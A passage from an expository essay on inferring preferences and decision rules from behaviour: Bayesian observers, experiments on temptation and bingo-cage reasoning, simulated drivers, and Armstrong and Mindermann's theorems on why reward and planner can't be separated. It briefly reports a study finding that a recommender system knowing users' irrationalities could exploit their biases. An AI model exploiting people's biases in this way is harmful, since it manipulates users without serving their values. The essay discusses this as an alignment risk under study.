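| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

*Assessing Bayes factor surfaces* recommends plotting the result as a surface over all the priors when there are two or more to vary. The menu in the food hall would be a good second axis.

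Another check is to strengthen or weaken the prior by raising it to a power and rescaling. Squaring the first observer's prior turns 0.8 into 0.94, and taking the square root turns 0.8 into 0.67. Across these priors, the probability that Ben prefers the café is between 0.14 and 0.29 after one walk and between 0.60 and 0.79 after the fork. For hierarchical models, *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) advises scaling only the top-level prior, which here is the prior on the population's shares. Scaling each person's prior as well would change the same assumption twice, perhaps in opposite directions.

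For complex models, recomputing everything under each prior can take too much computation. With a short list of planners and reward functions, the observer can instead publish the probability of the record under each pair, and readers can multiply these by their own priors. For Ben's walk, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.81. This doesn't work for changes to the settings within a class, because the published probabilities are already averages over those settings.

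A wide range of probabilities can still lead to the same decision. A friend who is ordering lunch for Ben, and only wants to get his favourite, should choose a doughnut after the first walk and the café after the fork, for any $q$ strictly between 0 and 1. But if the café is expensive, and the friend will order from it only when at least 80% sure that it is Ben's favourite, the prior affects the decision. After the fork, a friend who started with $q=0.2$ would order from the café, while one who started with $q=0.8$ would buy another doughnut.

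## What the method has recovered in experiments

Ben's preferences and habits were invented, so there was nothing to check the observer's answer against. Experiments with real people have a similar difficulty, because nobody can look up how a person decides. Cognitive scientists have compared the inferred explanations with those that other people give. Economists have usually set the objective by paying people to pursue it, and inferred only the decision rule. Machine learning researchers mostly simulate the agent, so they know the right answer in advance.

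### Tastes, beliefs and temptation together

Evans and colleagues left more open than almost anyone else. Their observer describes an agent by five unknowns,

$$\theta=(p(s),\,U,\,Y,\,k,\,\beta),$$

which are the agent's beliefs about which restaurants are open, how much it values each one, its type, how steeply it discounts, and how noisy its choices are. The type $Y$ settles whether the agent discounts at all and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. Every unknown has a uniform prior over a limited range, independent of the others. The researchers divided the ranges into a grid and computed the posterior by enumeration. The observer knows the map, and each meal has an immediate value and another one step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant now and regrettable afterwards.

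In the main example, the observer sees one agent on three outings like Ann's. The agent eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once, yet the observer puts the probability that it prefers the café at 0.59, with a margin of 0.05, because it reached the café by the detour that a sophisticated agent takes to avoid temptation. An agent that simply prefers doughnuts would go that way only by mistake. When Evans and colleagues made high noise less probable in the prior, the probability of a café preference rose. An observer who leaves out time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and has to treat the trip to the café as noise, which also makes the observer's predictions of later choices vague.

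The example shows that this kind of inference can reach a different conclusion from a simple count of choices. Whether that conclusion is correct can't be checked, because the researchers drew the outings themselves and there was no real agent with a preference. They therefore asked people to judge the same behaviour.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the naive walk, which ends at the second doughnut shop, or the sophisticated detour. They knew the agent was well informed, and they had already seen two outings that suggested it liked the café. They rated four explanations on a three-point scale, scoring giving in to temptation highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation highest for the detour.

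In the second experiment, people got no background information and wrote explanations in their own words, 31 of them for the naive walk and 40 for the detour. Explanations based on mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences now did better than temptation, both among the people and in the model. This is an effect of the automatic Occam's razor. If a doughnut is worth 4 to Ann and $k=1$, a naive Ann without noise makes the walk only if the café is worth between 12 and 16. Below that she goes straight to the nearest doughnut, and above it she resists the second shop. An Ann who thinks the nearest shop is closed makes the same walk for a much wider range of values.

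In the third experiment, 50 people saw all three outings, and 54% said that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the model's 59%, but the evidence is weak, because 27 people out of 50 is compatible with an even split. The two percentages also measure different things. If every judge had given the café the same 59% probability as the model, all 50 should have answered "café". The first two experiments are better evidence that people's explanations of behaviour match the model's. Such a match does not show that people are right, and Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority.

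### Sorting people by decision rule

El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, studied 257 students at four colleges in California. The experimenters had two bingo cages. Cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B held three of each. They chose a cage in secret and told the students the chance that it was A, which was 2, 3 or 4 in 6. They then drew six balls from it, putting each one back, and asked which cage the balls had come from. Each student answered between 14 and 21 such questions and learned the results only at the end.

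With three possible priors and seven possible counts of N, a student can face 21 situations, which allows over two million decision rules. El-Gamal and Grether kept the 512 rules of the form $(c_1,c_2,c_3)$, in which the student picks A if the number of Ns is above the cutoff $c_i$ for the $i$-th prior. The best rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is $(4,3,2)$. Someone who follows what psychologists call the representativeness heuristic, ignoring the prior and asking only which cage the sample resembles, uses $(3,3,3)$. Someone who gives the prior too much weight, a habit known as conservatism, might use $(5,3,1)$.

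The model also lets students slip. On a proportion $\varepsilon$ of questions, the same for everyone, they pick a cage at random. If $x$ of a student's $t$ answers agree with a rule, the probability of the answers under that rule is

$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{t-x}.$$

For any set of $k$ rules, the procedure assigns each student to the rule they broke least often. It then searches for the set with the highest total log-likelihood after subtracting a penalty of $3k\log 8+k\log 2+n\log k$ for $n$ students. The penalty comes from a prior in which each extra rule halves the probability, and all sets of $k$ rules and all assignments of students to them are equally likely.

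| Rules allowed | Bayes | Ignores the prior | Overweights the prior | Error rate $\varepsilon$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 | | | 0.380 | −2,205 |
| 2 | 162 | 95 | | 0.302 | −2,109 |
| 3 | 120 | 93 | 44 | 0.277 | −2,122 |

The two-rule version scores best and classes 63% of the students as Bayesian and 37% as ignoring the prior. The search selected these rules from 512 candidates, and psychologists had already described them, which is a good reason to take the result seriously.

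The labels given to individual students are less reliable. The Bayesian rule and the representativeness rule give different answers in only two of the 21 situations: four Ns when the chance of A is 2 in 6, and three Ns when it is 4 in 6. Those situations account for 1,025 of the 4,520 answers, or about four per student. The Bayesian and conservative rules also differ in just two situations, which came up fewer than twice per student on average. In El-Gamal and Grether's simulations, with an error rate of 0.3 and about as many questions as in the experiment, their procedure misclassified around 15% of artificial Bayesians.

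The analysis assumes, rather than infers, that every student wanted to name the right cage. The experimenters offered about half of the students a $10 bonus if their answer to one randomly chosen question was correct, and paid the others a flat fee. The procedure classed 68% of the bonus group as Bayesian and 58% of the flat-fee group, which also had a higher error rate. The bonus may have made students think harder, but an observer who did not know about the payments could not have distinguished students who cared less from students who reasoned worse.

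### The same choices under another model of error

Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, went back to the answers of 221 of these students with a different account of their mistakes. In the original model, a student who slips does so however clear the evidence is. Mu and colleagues instead made errors rarer when the student's own probability for cage A, written $\hat P$, is far from one half:

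$$P(\text{choose A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat P-1/2)/\sigma}}.$$

They estimated how much weight $\hat P$ gives to the balls drawn and how much to the announced prior. A perfect Bayesian gives each a weight of 1.

The new model fitted much better than a single cutoff rule, with a log-likelihood of −1,773 compared with −1,952 for the same number of parameters. If one rule has to describe everybody, the cutoff method chooses Bayes, whereas the new model gave a weight of 2.38 to the balls and 1.86 to the prior, so the typical student leans towards representativeness. When Mu and colleagues moved the noise from the choice into the belief, the weights were 1.05 and 0.97, which is statistically indistinguishable from Bayes, but this version fitted worse.

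They then allowed three types of student and estimated them in two ways. The first method assigns each student to a single type, as El-Gamal and Grether did, and the second gives each student a probability of belonging to every type. Both methods produced one large type, with 48.6% of the students by the first and 50.6% by the second. In the first method's estimates, the beliefs of students in this type stay very close to one half whatever they see, but the students act on the tiny differences from one half with almost no noise. In the second method's estimates, they have ordinary beliefs that give the balls about twice the weight of the prior.

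The two methods predict nearly the same choices, even though these descriptions sound incompatible. Only the ratio $(\hat P-\tfrac12)/\sigma$ affects what a student does, as with the cat's desires and its noise. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about where students switch from one cage to the other, but much poorer evidence about what they believe.

Mu and colleagues also gave tasks of this kind to several versions of ChatGPT. They measured efficiency, the expected number of correct answers as a share of what a perfect Bayesian would get. In a version with seven balls, GPT-3.5 scored 12.1% below the human students and GPT-4o scored 1% above them, while the later o1 model came close to the maximum. GPT-3.5's written answers often left out the prior, a mistake like the one El-Gamal and Grether had inferred from choices alone.

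### Decisions that affect later ones

Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004), in *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, used a harder task in which, unlike in the bingo-cage task, each choice affects the situations that follow. Chance also plays a part. People practised and then played for money, so payment again determined the objective.

The researchers described each type by a flexible formula for how it values the future, and inferred the formulas and the number of types from the choices instead of starting from a list of candidate rules. They found three types, which they named "Near Rational", "Fatalist" and "Confused". This approach can discover a rule that nobody thought to list, but it returns a fitted formula, and the researchers have to decide afterwards what kind of thinking the formula represents.

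In Houser and Winter (2002), in *How Do Behavioral Assumptions Affect Structural Inference?*, the observer has to infer a preference as well as a rule. The 68 participants shopped for an imaginary "widget" worth 100 tokens. Visiting a shop cost one token, and prices varied around an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Half the shops, at random, could deliver at once and half only after 14 days, and a participant who chose the later delivery also received the real money 14 days later. Payment thus fixed every part of the objective except the value of money in two weeks compared with money today. (The analysis also assumes that people don't mind risk.)

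Houser and Winter estimated this discount factor under three assumptions. The weakest was that people prefer more money to less, which uses only the final purchase in each game. For 38 of the 68 participants, it ruled out no value between 0 and 1. The second was that everyone searches optimally. The third was that each person uses one of 26 rules: the optimal one, six sensible shortcuts and 19 cruder ones. They then used El-Gamal and Grether's procedure to find the combination of rule and discount factor that best matched each person's choices.

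The optimal rule matched up to 88% of all choices, while the best shortcut matched 96%. Someone who uses that shortcut stops searching once the best available profit passes a threshold. The threshold starts at half a standard deviation, or 5 tokens, and falls with each token spent on searching. The optimal rule was among the best explanations for only five people, and for each of them a shortcut explained the choices equally well.

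The average discount factor inferred by assuming optimality was 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the list of rules, but the difference was not statistically significant. One would expect a lower estimate because people stopped searching earlier than a patient optimiser would, and an observer who assumes optimality can explain this only by impatience. The choice of assumption mattered more for individuals. Participants had filled in a questionnaire on how much they consider the future consequences of their actions, and their scores were significantly correlated with the discount factors from the list of rules, but not with those from either of the other methods.

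So an observer who assumes the wrong planner may get a population's average preference roughly right and still misjudge the people in it. Even the average calls for caution. Many participants' choices fitted a range of discount factors equally well, and Houser and Winter took the midpoint, which tends to pull different methods towards similar averages. A factor of 0.70 every two weeks would also make a payment a year away worth about a ten-thousandth of its face value. People that impatient about everything would never save, so the estimate probably includes something besides impatience, such as a dislike of risk or of having to wait for an envelope.

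### Simulated drivers with known biases

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, know the true answer because they create the agents. Their simulated driver first decides which objects on the road to think about and then drives as if the others did not exist. If $C$ is the set of objects it considers, it picks $C$ with probability

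$$\pi_\lambda(C\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(V(s,\pi_C)-|C|+\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(s,C)\Big).$$

Here $V(s,\pi_C)$ is how well the driver would really do using that simplified picture, and $|C|$ is the number of objects in it, which represents mental effort. In the simplest version, $\phi_i$ counts the objects of kind $i$ in $C$, so a negative $\lambda_i$ means the driver tends to overlook that kind of object. The observer knows the reward function and the rest of the model, sees only the driving, and looks for the values of $\lambda$ that make that driving most probable.

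Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method on a small grid with ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars. They created 1,000 drivers with biases between −50 and 50 and gave the observer 125 trips by each. The observer recovered the biases about ice and cones well but did worse with parked cars, because those biases rarely affected whether a driver noticed a car. Under the formula, if overlooking a certain parked car would lose the driver 100 points, the log-odds of noticing it are $100-1+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the bias. This is between 49 and 149 for every bias in the range, so the driver almost always notices the car. If overlooking a cone would lose the driver 10 points, the log-odds run from −41 to 59, so the bias determines whether the driver is likely to notice it. An observer can measure a bias only in situations where it changes what the agent does, and a sensible agent's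 worst biases may seldom do so.

They also tested whether ordinary IRL could imitate such a driver by adding a bonus for driving on ice to the true reward function. The noise level and discount factor were also fitted. The original driver visited two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver visited the first and largely avoided the second. It was also much more erratic and sometimes missed its destination. In this scenario at least, none of the rewards they tried compensated for using the wrong planner.

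The largest test used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The biases here affected which other vehicles a driver attends to, based on their position, their heading and whether they are closing in. The researchers simulated 215 drivers, each with its own three biases, and reliably recovered the biases from 80 nine-second trips per driver, or 12 minutes of driving. A neural network controlled each simulated driver, and some vehicles were hidden from it according to the same formula that the observer inverted to infer the biases. The test therefore shows that 12 minutes of data is enough when the model is right. Human drivers may shift their attention during a trip, which the model doesn't allow for, and the observer would also have to infer their objectives.

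### Behaviour as short programs

Jha and colleagues represent scripts as short programs written by a language model. Their method, ROTE, prompts the model with an agent's actions so far to generate many Python programs that would produce the same actions. It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule and predicts the next action from the most probable ones. Because the model writes new candidates for each agent, researchers don't have to foresee every script.

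The researchers wrote ten scripts for agents in a grid world with coloured blocks, from patrolling to searching for all the green blocks, and recorded 100 runs of each. ROTE predicted the agents' actions better than a method that infers beliefs and goals, a neural network trained to imitate the agents, and a language model asked directly for the next move. The programs ROTE inferred in one layout also gave the best predictions when the same agent appeared in a new layout.

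In a test with people, ten participants acted out the scripts, and another 25 watched recordings and predicted what would come next. ROTE predicted the next action about as well as these observers, but this result has limited generality because the people whose behaviour it predicted were following scripts. The observers were much better on some tasks, including one with an obvious goal, moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In a household simulator where language models controlled the agents, ROTE again made the best predictions, but forcing its programs into a rigid script format made its predictions significantly worse.

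All these scores are for predicting actions. Jha and colleagues did not test whether ROTE had found the agent's goal, or even whether ROTE's program worked the same way as the script that produced the behaviour.

### What each study could check

The observer in these studies never inferred both the objective and the decision procedure of real people and then compared both with the truth.

| Study | What the observer had to infer | Truth available to check against | Data from the assumed model |
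|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Preferences, beliefs, type, discounting, noise | No, only other people's judgements | Invented walks, chosen to illustrate the model |
| El-Gamal and Grether | Each student's rule, the number of rules, the error rate | Only in simulations | No, students |
| Mu and colleagues | Weights on evidence and prior, noise, types | No | No, students |
| Houser and colleagues | Number and nature of the rules | No | No, paid participants |
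| Houser and Winter | Each person's rule and discount factor | No, only a questionnaire | No, paid participants |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Three attention biases | Yes | Yes |
| Jha and colleagues | A program that reproduces the behaviour | For actions, yes; goals not tested | Partly: scripted agents, people acting out scripts, language models |

An experimenter could at least check the inferred objective by choosing what to pay people for and not telling the observer. If the bingo-cage experiment paid some students twice as much for correctly naming A as for correctly naming B, a perfect Bayesian would name A whenever its probability was above one third, which gives the cutoffs $(3,2,1)$. An observer who considered unequal payments and knew the students were perfect Bayesians could recover the payment ratio from these cutoffs. But a student with equal payments who thinks the odds of cage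 A are twice what the experimenter announced would also use $(3,2,1)$ and give the same answer in each of the 21 situations.

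## What no amount of behaviour can settle

Further questions about the bingo cages, however many, would not show whether a student earns more for naming cage A or overestimates its odds. Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally that if the observer makes no assumptions about the planner, even perfect knowledge of the policy gives no information about the reward function. They also argued that preferring simple explanations, the usual solution to such problems, fails here.

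### Every objective fits every behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$ there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose Ben passes a doughnut shop on his way to the café and stops for a doughnut every day. He may love doughnuts, or he may prefer the café and stop out of a habit that has nothing to do with his preferences. If he stops out of habit, his behaviour is compatible with any preference, even a wish to go hungry.

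The observer can rule out any planner that could not produce Ben's policy whatever the reward function. Each remaining planner limits which reward functions Ben could have, so the observer's conclusions take the form "either he wants this, or he decides like that". Armstrong and Mindermann find an example in the work of Evans and colleagues, where one record of an agent's behaviour showed that the agent either chose very noisily or was a naive discounter.

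A second environment removed the ambiguity in the case of the cat and the jammed door. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists strong assumptions under which such experiments can identify a goal. The observer has to see everything and be able to design the environments, and the agent has to maximise its utility perfectly in both new and old environments. An agent with an unknown planner might not maximise anything, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Watching Ben in other streets and cities would only add to the habits that his planner has to contain.

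### How much a wrong guess can cost

A second theorem shows that the observer cannot even find a policy that would serve Ben tolerably well whatever he wants. The theorem assumes that any reward function with values between −1 and 1 is possible, so if $R$ is possible, then $-R$, which ranks everything in the opposite order, is possible too.

Take any $R$, and let $b$ and $w$ be the values of the best and the worst policy under it. If the observer's chosen policy is worth $v$ under $R$, its regret is $b-v$. Under $-R$, the best attainable value is $-w$ and the chosen policy is worth $-v$, so its regret is $v-w$. The two regrets add up to $b-w$, so at least one of them is half of that or more. The difference $b-w$ is also the most that any policy can lose under $R$. Choosing the $R$ for which it is largest gives

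$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

By the first theorem, both $R$ and $-R$ fit Ben's behaviour, so the observer cannot use that behaviour to avoid the worse of the two.

A friend who orders lunch for Ben every day has the same problem on a small scale. Suppose Ben's favourite meal is worth 1 to him and the other one −1. Always ordering from the café loses nothing if he likes the café better, and 2 a day if he doesn't. Alternating between the two meals loses 1 a day on average in either case, which is half the maximum loss. By the theorem, no plan can guarantee a smaller loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the bound of one half to any sufficiently varied set of possible reward functions.

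*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) had already proved this bound for a robot that observes only a corrupted version of its true reward. If the robot suspects that its high reward for showering is an error, it can bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes may be the error. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that it had taken little work to transfer this theorem to preferences, with the unknown planner in place of the unknown corruption. The reviewer advised them to emphasise their result about simplicity more, since it was new.

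The theorem concerns only the worst case, so it is a weaker guide to action than it looks. If the friend is 95% sure that Ben prefers the café, ordering from it every day loses an expected 0.1 a day, but the friend needs some reason to be 95% sure.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists always have infinitely many explanations that fit their data, and they mostly ignore the complicated ones. Other theorems showing that learning is impossible without assumptions usually no longer apply once one assumes that simple explanations are more probable.

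The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K_L(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program in a fixed programming language $L$ that outputs $x$. A list of a thousand lunches that alternate between doughnuts and noodles has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A list of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list itself. A simplicity prior gives each pair of planner and reward function a weight of $2^{-K_L(p,R)}$, so every extra bit of complexity halves the pair's probability.

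If a planner and reward function fit Ben's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function reproduces that behaviour. No such pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that are hardly any longer than that program, which they call degenerate.

The simplest consists of the planner from the first theorem, which they call indifferent, and a reward of zero for everything. Another uses a *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward and never looks ahead. Its reward function pays for doing whatever the policy does:

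$$p_g(R)(s)=\arg\max_a R(s,a),\qquad R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The remaining pair is the negative of the greedy one. Every planner $p$ has a reversed version $-p$, which treats each reward function as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged, because $(-p)(-R)=p(R)$.

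| Planner | Reward function | What a helper would conclude about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Ben's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to him |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ben does, 0 for anything else | He never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ben does, 0 for anything else | Everything he does is a mistake |

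A program for one of these pairs can be the shortest program for $\pi$ plus a line or two, such as "ignore the reward function" or "return 1 if this is the action that $\pi$ gives". If $C$ bits are enough for any such addition, each pair needs at most $K_L(\pi)+4C$ bits. This part of the argument is a proof, provided the language is what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable, so that small additions are short in it.

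An observer could explicitly rule out these three pairs, but others are nearly as bad. In each of the three, either the planner or the reward function is trivial. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of all states and the greedy planner in the other half.

Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help either. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of complexity that add the running time, or its logarithm, to the length. The indifferent pair does well on both, because it takes hardly any longer to run than $\pi$ itself. The greedy planner has to run $\pi$ once for every available action to find out which one earns the reward, unless it may read the source code of the reward function. In that case it can be about as fast as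 the indifferent pair, because it can detect that the code is only a wrapper around $\pi$, remove the wrapper and run $\pi$ once.

### Whether the sensible explanation could be the shortest

None of this would matter if the sensible pair, the one that people would accept as a fair account of what Ben wants and where he goes wrong, were shorter still. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much longer. Their argument uses a measure of how much immediate reward an agent gives up in each state:

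$$B(s)=R(s,\pi(s))-\max_a R(s,a).$$

For the first two degenerate pairs, $B$ is 0 in every state, and for the third it is −1 in every state. For a person who plans and makes mistakes, $B$ varies from state to state. The overconfident student gives up nothing by resting on Monday, 1 by writing on Tuesday when the section is unfinished, and nothing on Tuesday when it is finished. Over a whole life, $B$ would be a very complicated function.

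A sensible pair contains enough information to produce both $\pi$ and $B$. If $B$ is complicated to describe even when $\pi$ is known, the sensible pair must be longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann made this condition the premise of a theorem in the version they submitted for review. The reviewer who had commented on the regret bound called the condition a strong, unjustified assumption and pointed out that the constant $C$ might be large, which would make the theorem not very informative. The reviewer found the explanation in their response convincing, but the published paper presents the claim as a conjecture.

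The sensible pair may not be more complex than the degenerate ones. Suppose that Ben has a set of preferences and a procedure for acting on them, and that the shortest program for his behaviour describes both and runs the procedure on the preferences. Every degenerate pair contains a program for $\pi$, so it would contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer. The sensible pair is enormously complicated, but so is Ben's behaviour, and nobody has shown that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour.

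The argument for the conjecture also seems to prove too much, since the same reasoning would show that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions. The same construction gives an alternative description with no initial conditions and a single law listing everything that happens, and this is hardly longer than the shortest description.

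But the two cases differ in two ways. A physicist can set up new initial conditions in a laboratory and check whether the same laws still hold, whereas nobody can give Ben a different reward function and watch the same planner work on it. Also, any division into laws and initial conditions that gives the right history is enough for prediction, but a helper needs the correct division into planner and reward function.

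Simplicity also depends on the language. An object's complexity can differ between two programming languages by up to the length of a program that translates between them, and for any pair of objective and way of deciding, some language represents the pair with a single symbol. An observer could therefore choose a language with a rich vocabulary for human desires and weaknesses, in which "he gave in to temptation" is a short expression. People more or less do this already. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) alludes to the thunder god Thor, who can seem a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, although a program for a god's mind would be far longer. Designing such a language might well work, but the observer would have to know a good deal about human psychology to do it.

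### Reversed planners

Even if the sensible pair $(\dot p,\dot R)$ were the shortest of all, the reversed pair $(-\dot p,-\dot R)$ would still produce the same behaviour. According to the reversed pair, Ben hates everything he appears to like, and his planner does the opposite of what he wants. A friend who believed this and tried to help Ben would do him as much harm as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the two pairs have roughly the same complexity in any reasonable language, since each is the other with two minus signs added. A small difference could still matter under a simplicity prior. If the minus signs make the reversed pair seven bits longer, it is 128 times less probable. But which pair is shorter depends on how one writes the program. Engineers often write programs that minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, and such a program does the same calculation as a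 reversed planner with a reversed reward. One can interpret the number it minimises as either bad or good for the agent.

Opposite objectives can explain the same behaviour even when the agent reasons sensibly under both. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. In this situation, her two possible reward functions are exact opposites, and so are her two possible estimates of who has the better hand.

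For the Ben who chose between a café and a doughnut shop, we can calculate how much the reversed planners matter. Let $q$ now stand for their total share of the prior, divided among them in the same proportions as among the originals. The two preferences are opposites, and the observer considers them equally likely beforehand. A reversed planner with one preference behaves exactly like the original planner with the other. The reversed planners therefore explain any record exactly as well as the originals do, but they lead to the opposite conclusion. If $P$ is the probability that Ben prefers the café when the observer leaves them out, including them changes it to

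$$(1-q)P+q(1-P).$$

The table applies this to the observer who gave the near-optimal planner a prior of 0.8.

| Share of reversed planners | One walk | One walk and the fork | Two walks and two forks | Endless café choices at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If every planner has a reversed twin with the same prior weight, the probability that Ben prefers a given meal is exactly one half, whatever he does. The observer can still learn how much the difference between the meals matters to Ben and how reliably he acts on it.

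A weak prior against reversed planners is enough to avoid this. If they get a 1% share of the prior, the observer's answers hardly differ from those of one who never considered them. The friend orders from the expensive café only when at least 80% sure, and would still order from it after two walks and two forks with any share up to 16%. So the helper needs only to assume that people seldom pursue the exact opposite of what they want. But the observer can't learn this from the record. Reversed planners fit everything Ben does as well as the originals, so the observer's estimate of $q$ never changes.

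The share would change if the observer had an opinion about what Ben wants. Suppose the observer starts 90% sure that Ben prefers the café, and thinks his planner is equally likely to be a near-optimal one or the reverse of one. If Ben then picks the café at the fork, the probability that his planner is near-optimal rises from 50% to 82%. The probability that he prefers the café stays at 90%.

A prior against reversed planners does not help us tell whether Ben is near-optimal or follows a rule of thumb, and most disputes about real people are over this kind of question.

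### Six explanations for one bid

Armstrong's *Toy model* shows how ordinary biases produce the same problem. A person is bidding for chocolate in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best bid is what the chocolate is worth to the bidder. Before each sale, the announcer mentions a random number and describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". Suppose the person bids 6 for milk and 4 for dark, and either bid is 1 higher after a high number and 1 lower after a low one.

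The number may affect the person's answer through *anchoring*, the well-documented tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Or the person may be perfectly rational and enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard.

Three explanations account for the difference between milk and dark. The person may prefer milk. They may prefer dark, valuing it at 6 and milk at 4, and have a bias that adds 2 to the bid when they hear "sweet" and subtracts 2 when they hear "sour". Or they may prefer dark, but the words really make them enjoy the milk more and the dark less, as a placebo might. This gives six combinations with the same bids. In two of them, the person prefers dark chocolate and bids too little for it by mistake.

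Armstrong argues that an observer can keep the hypothesis of perfect rationality even after a further experiment, such as letting the bidder choose the number. Someone who enjoys naming prices close to the number should ask for a low one, so that they can enjoy naming a low price. A bidder with the anchoring bias should ask for the price they already meant to bid, or pick at random if they don't know they have it. But the observer can save the hypothesis by adding another pleasure, that of naming one's true valuation when asked for a number. This sounds contrived to us because we assume that people want money for what it buys and see no point in a random number. Armstrong accepts that these assumptions are true, but a machine that has only watched people bid doesn't have them.

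*Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their complete policy does. The size of the difference varies from case to case. Choosing among six equally likely explanations takes $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits, so in a case like this an observer may need very little information beyond the behaviour, provided it is the right information.

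### Shorter lists of planners

These theorems did not affect any of the experiments with decision rules, because the researchers never allowed every possible planner. Armstrong and Mindermann count only six planners in the work of Evans and colleagues, none of them reversed, so they are not surprised that the inference worked. They do not mean this as a criticism, since they hold that nobody can infer anything without some such assumption.

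Fixing the planner also makes simplicity useful again. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes Orseau and colleagues' method for telling agents from devices as combining a simplicity prior over objectives with one fixed model of how an agent acts. Under such a model, "Reach the red balloon" is a much shorter objective than a list of rewards for each recorded move, and the observer rightly prefers it. Simplicity fails when the observer applies it to the planner and the objective together, because any complexity can be shifted from one to the other.

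So the theorems don't invalidate the methods of the earlier sections, but every conclusion those methods reach depends on which planners are on the list. We can safely leave out some planners. Almost everyone would exclude one that turns every wish into its opposite, and would reject the indifferent planner as an account of a whole human life. Leaving out the possibility that Ben stops for doughnuts by habit is much more questionable.

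### Prediction does not settle it

Two years before these results, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano came to a similar conclusion without a proof. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), he imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, who has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open.

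His reason is that machine learning lacks a criterion for success here. More accurate models are normally better, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only imitates them, and a model of their mistakes can be wrong without making any prediction worse. Christiano thought that describing how people depart from rationality would probably be no easier than describing all of human behaviour.

This worry is more practical than the theorems, because excluding absurd planners doesn't remove it. Christiano acknowledged that it matters less in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is good enough. He doubted that the same would be true of designing a city or running a company. He expected ordinary progress in AI to bring good predictions of human behaviour, leaving the part of the problem that prediction doesn't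 solve.

Even a good model of people's mistakes would carry a risk. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, modelled a recommendation system with varying amounts of knowledge about its users. They concluded that knowledge of users' irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of their values, because the system can exploit people's biases without giving them anything they value. They therefore prefer that AI systems learn values directly, rather than learn biases first and then deduce values from behaviour.

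Christiano also suggested that the question may have no answer. People's decisions come from many interacting processes that evolved because they helped people to reproduce, and there may be no fact about what a perfected version of a given person would do. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system has a goal. A mouse that runs through a maze towards some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, some ingredient of cheese or just an end to its hunger. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that looks for it behaves the same as one that wanders at random. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

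However, experiments can answer many of their questions about the mouse, for example by replacing the cheese, offering the ingredients separately, or feeding the mouse first. These ambiguities resemble those of the cat in a single flat. If the observer assumes that the mouse pursues what it wants, further observation reduces them, but not the ambiguity between a planner and its reversal.

### Is and ought

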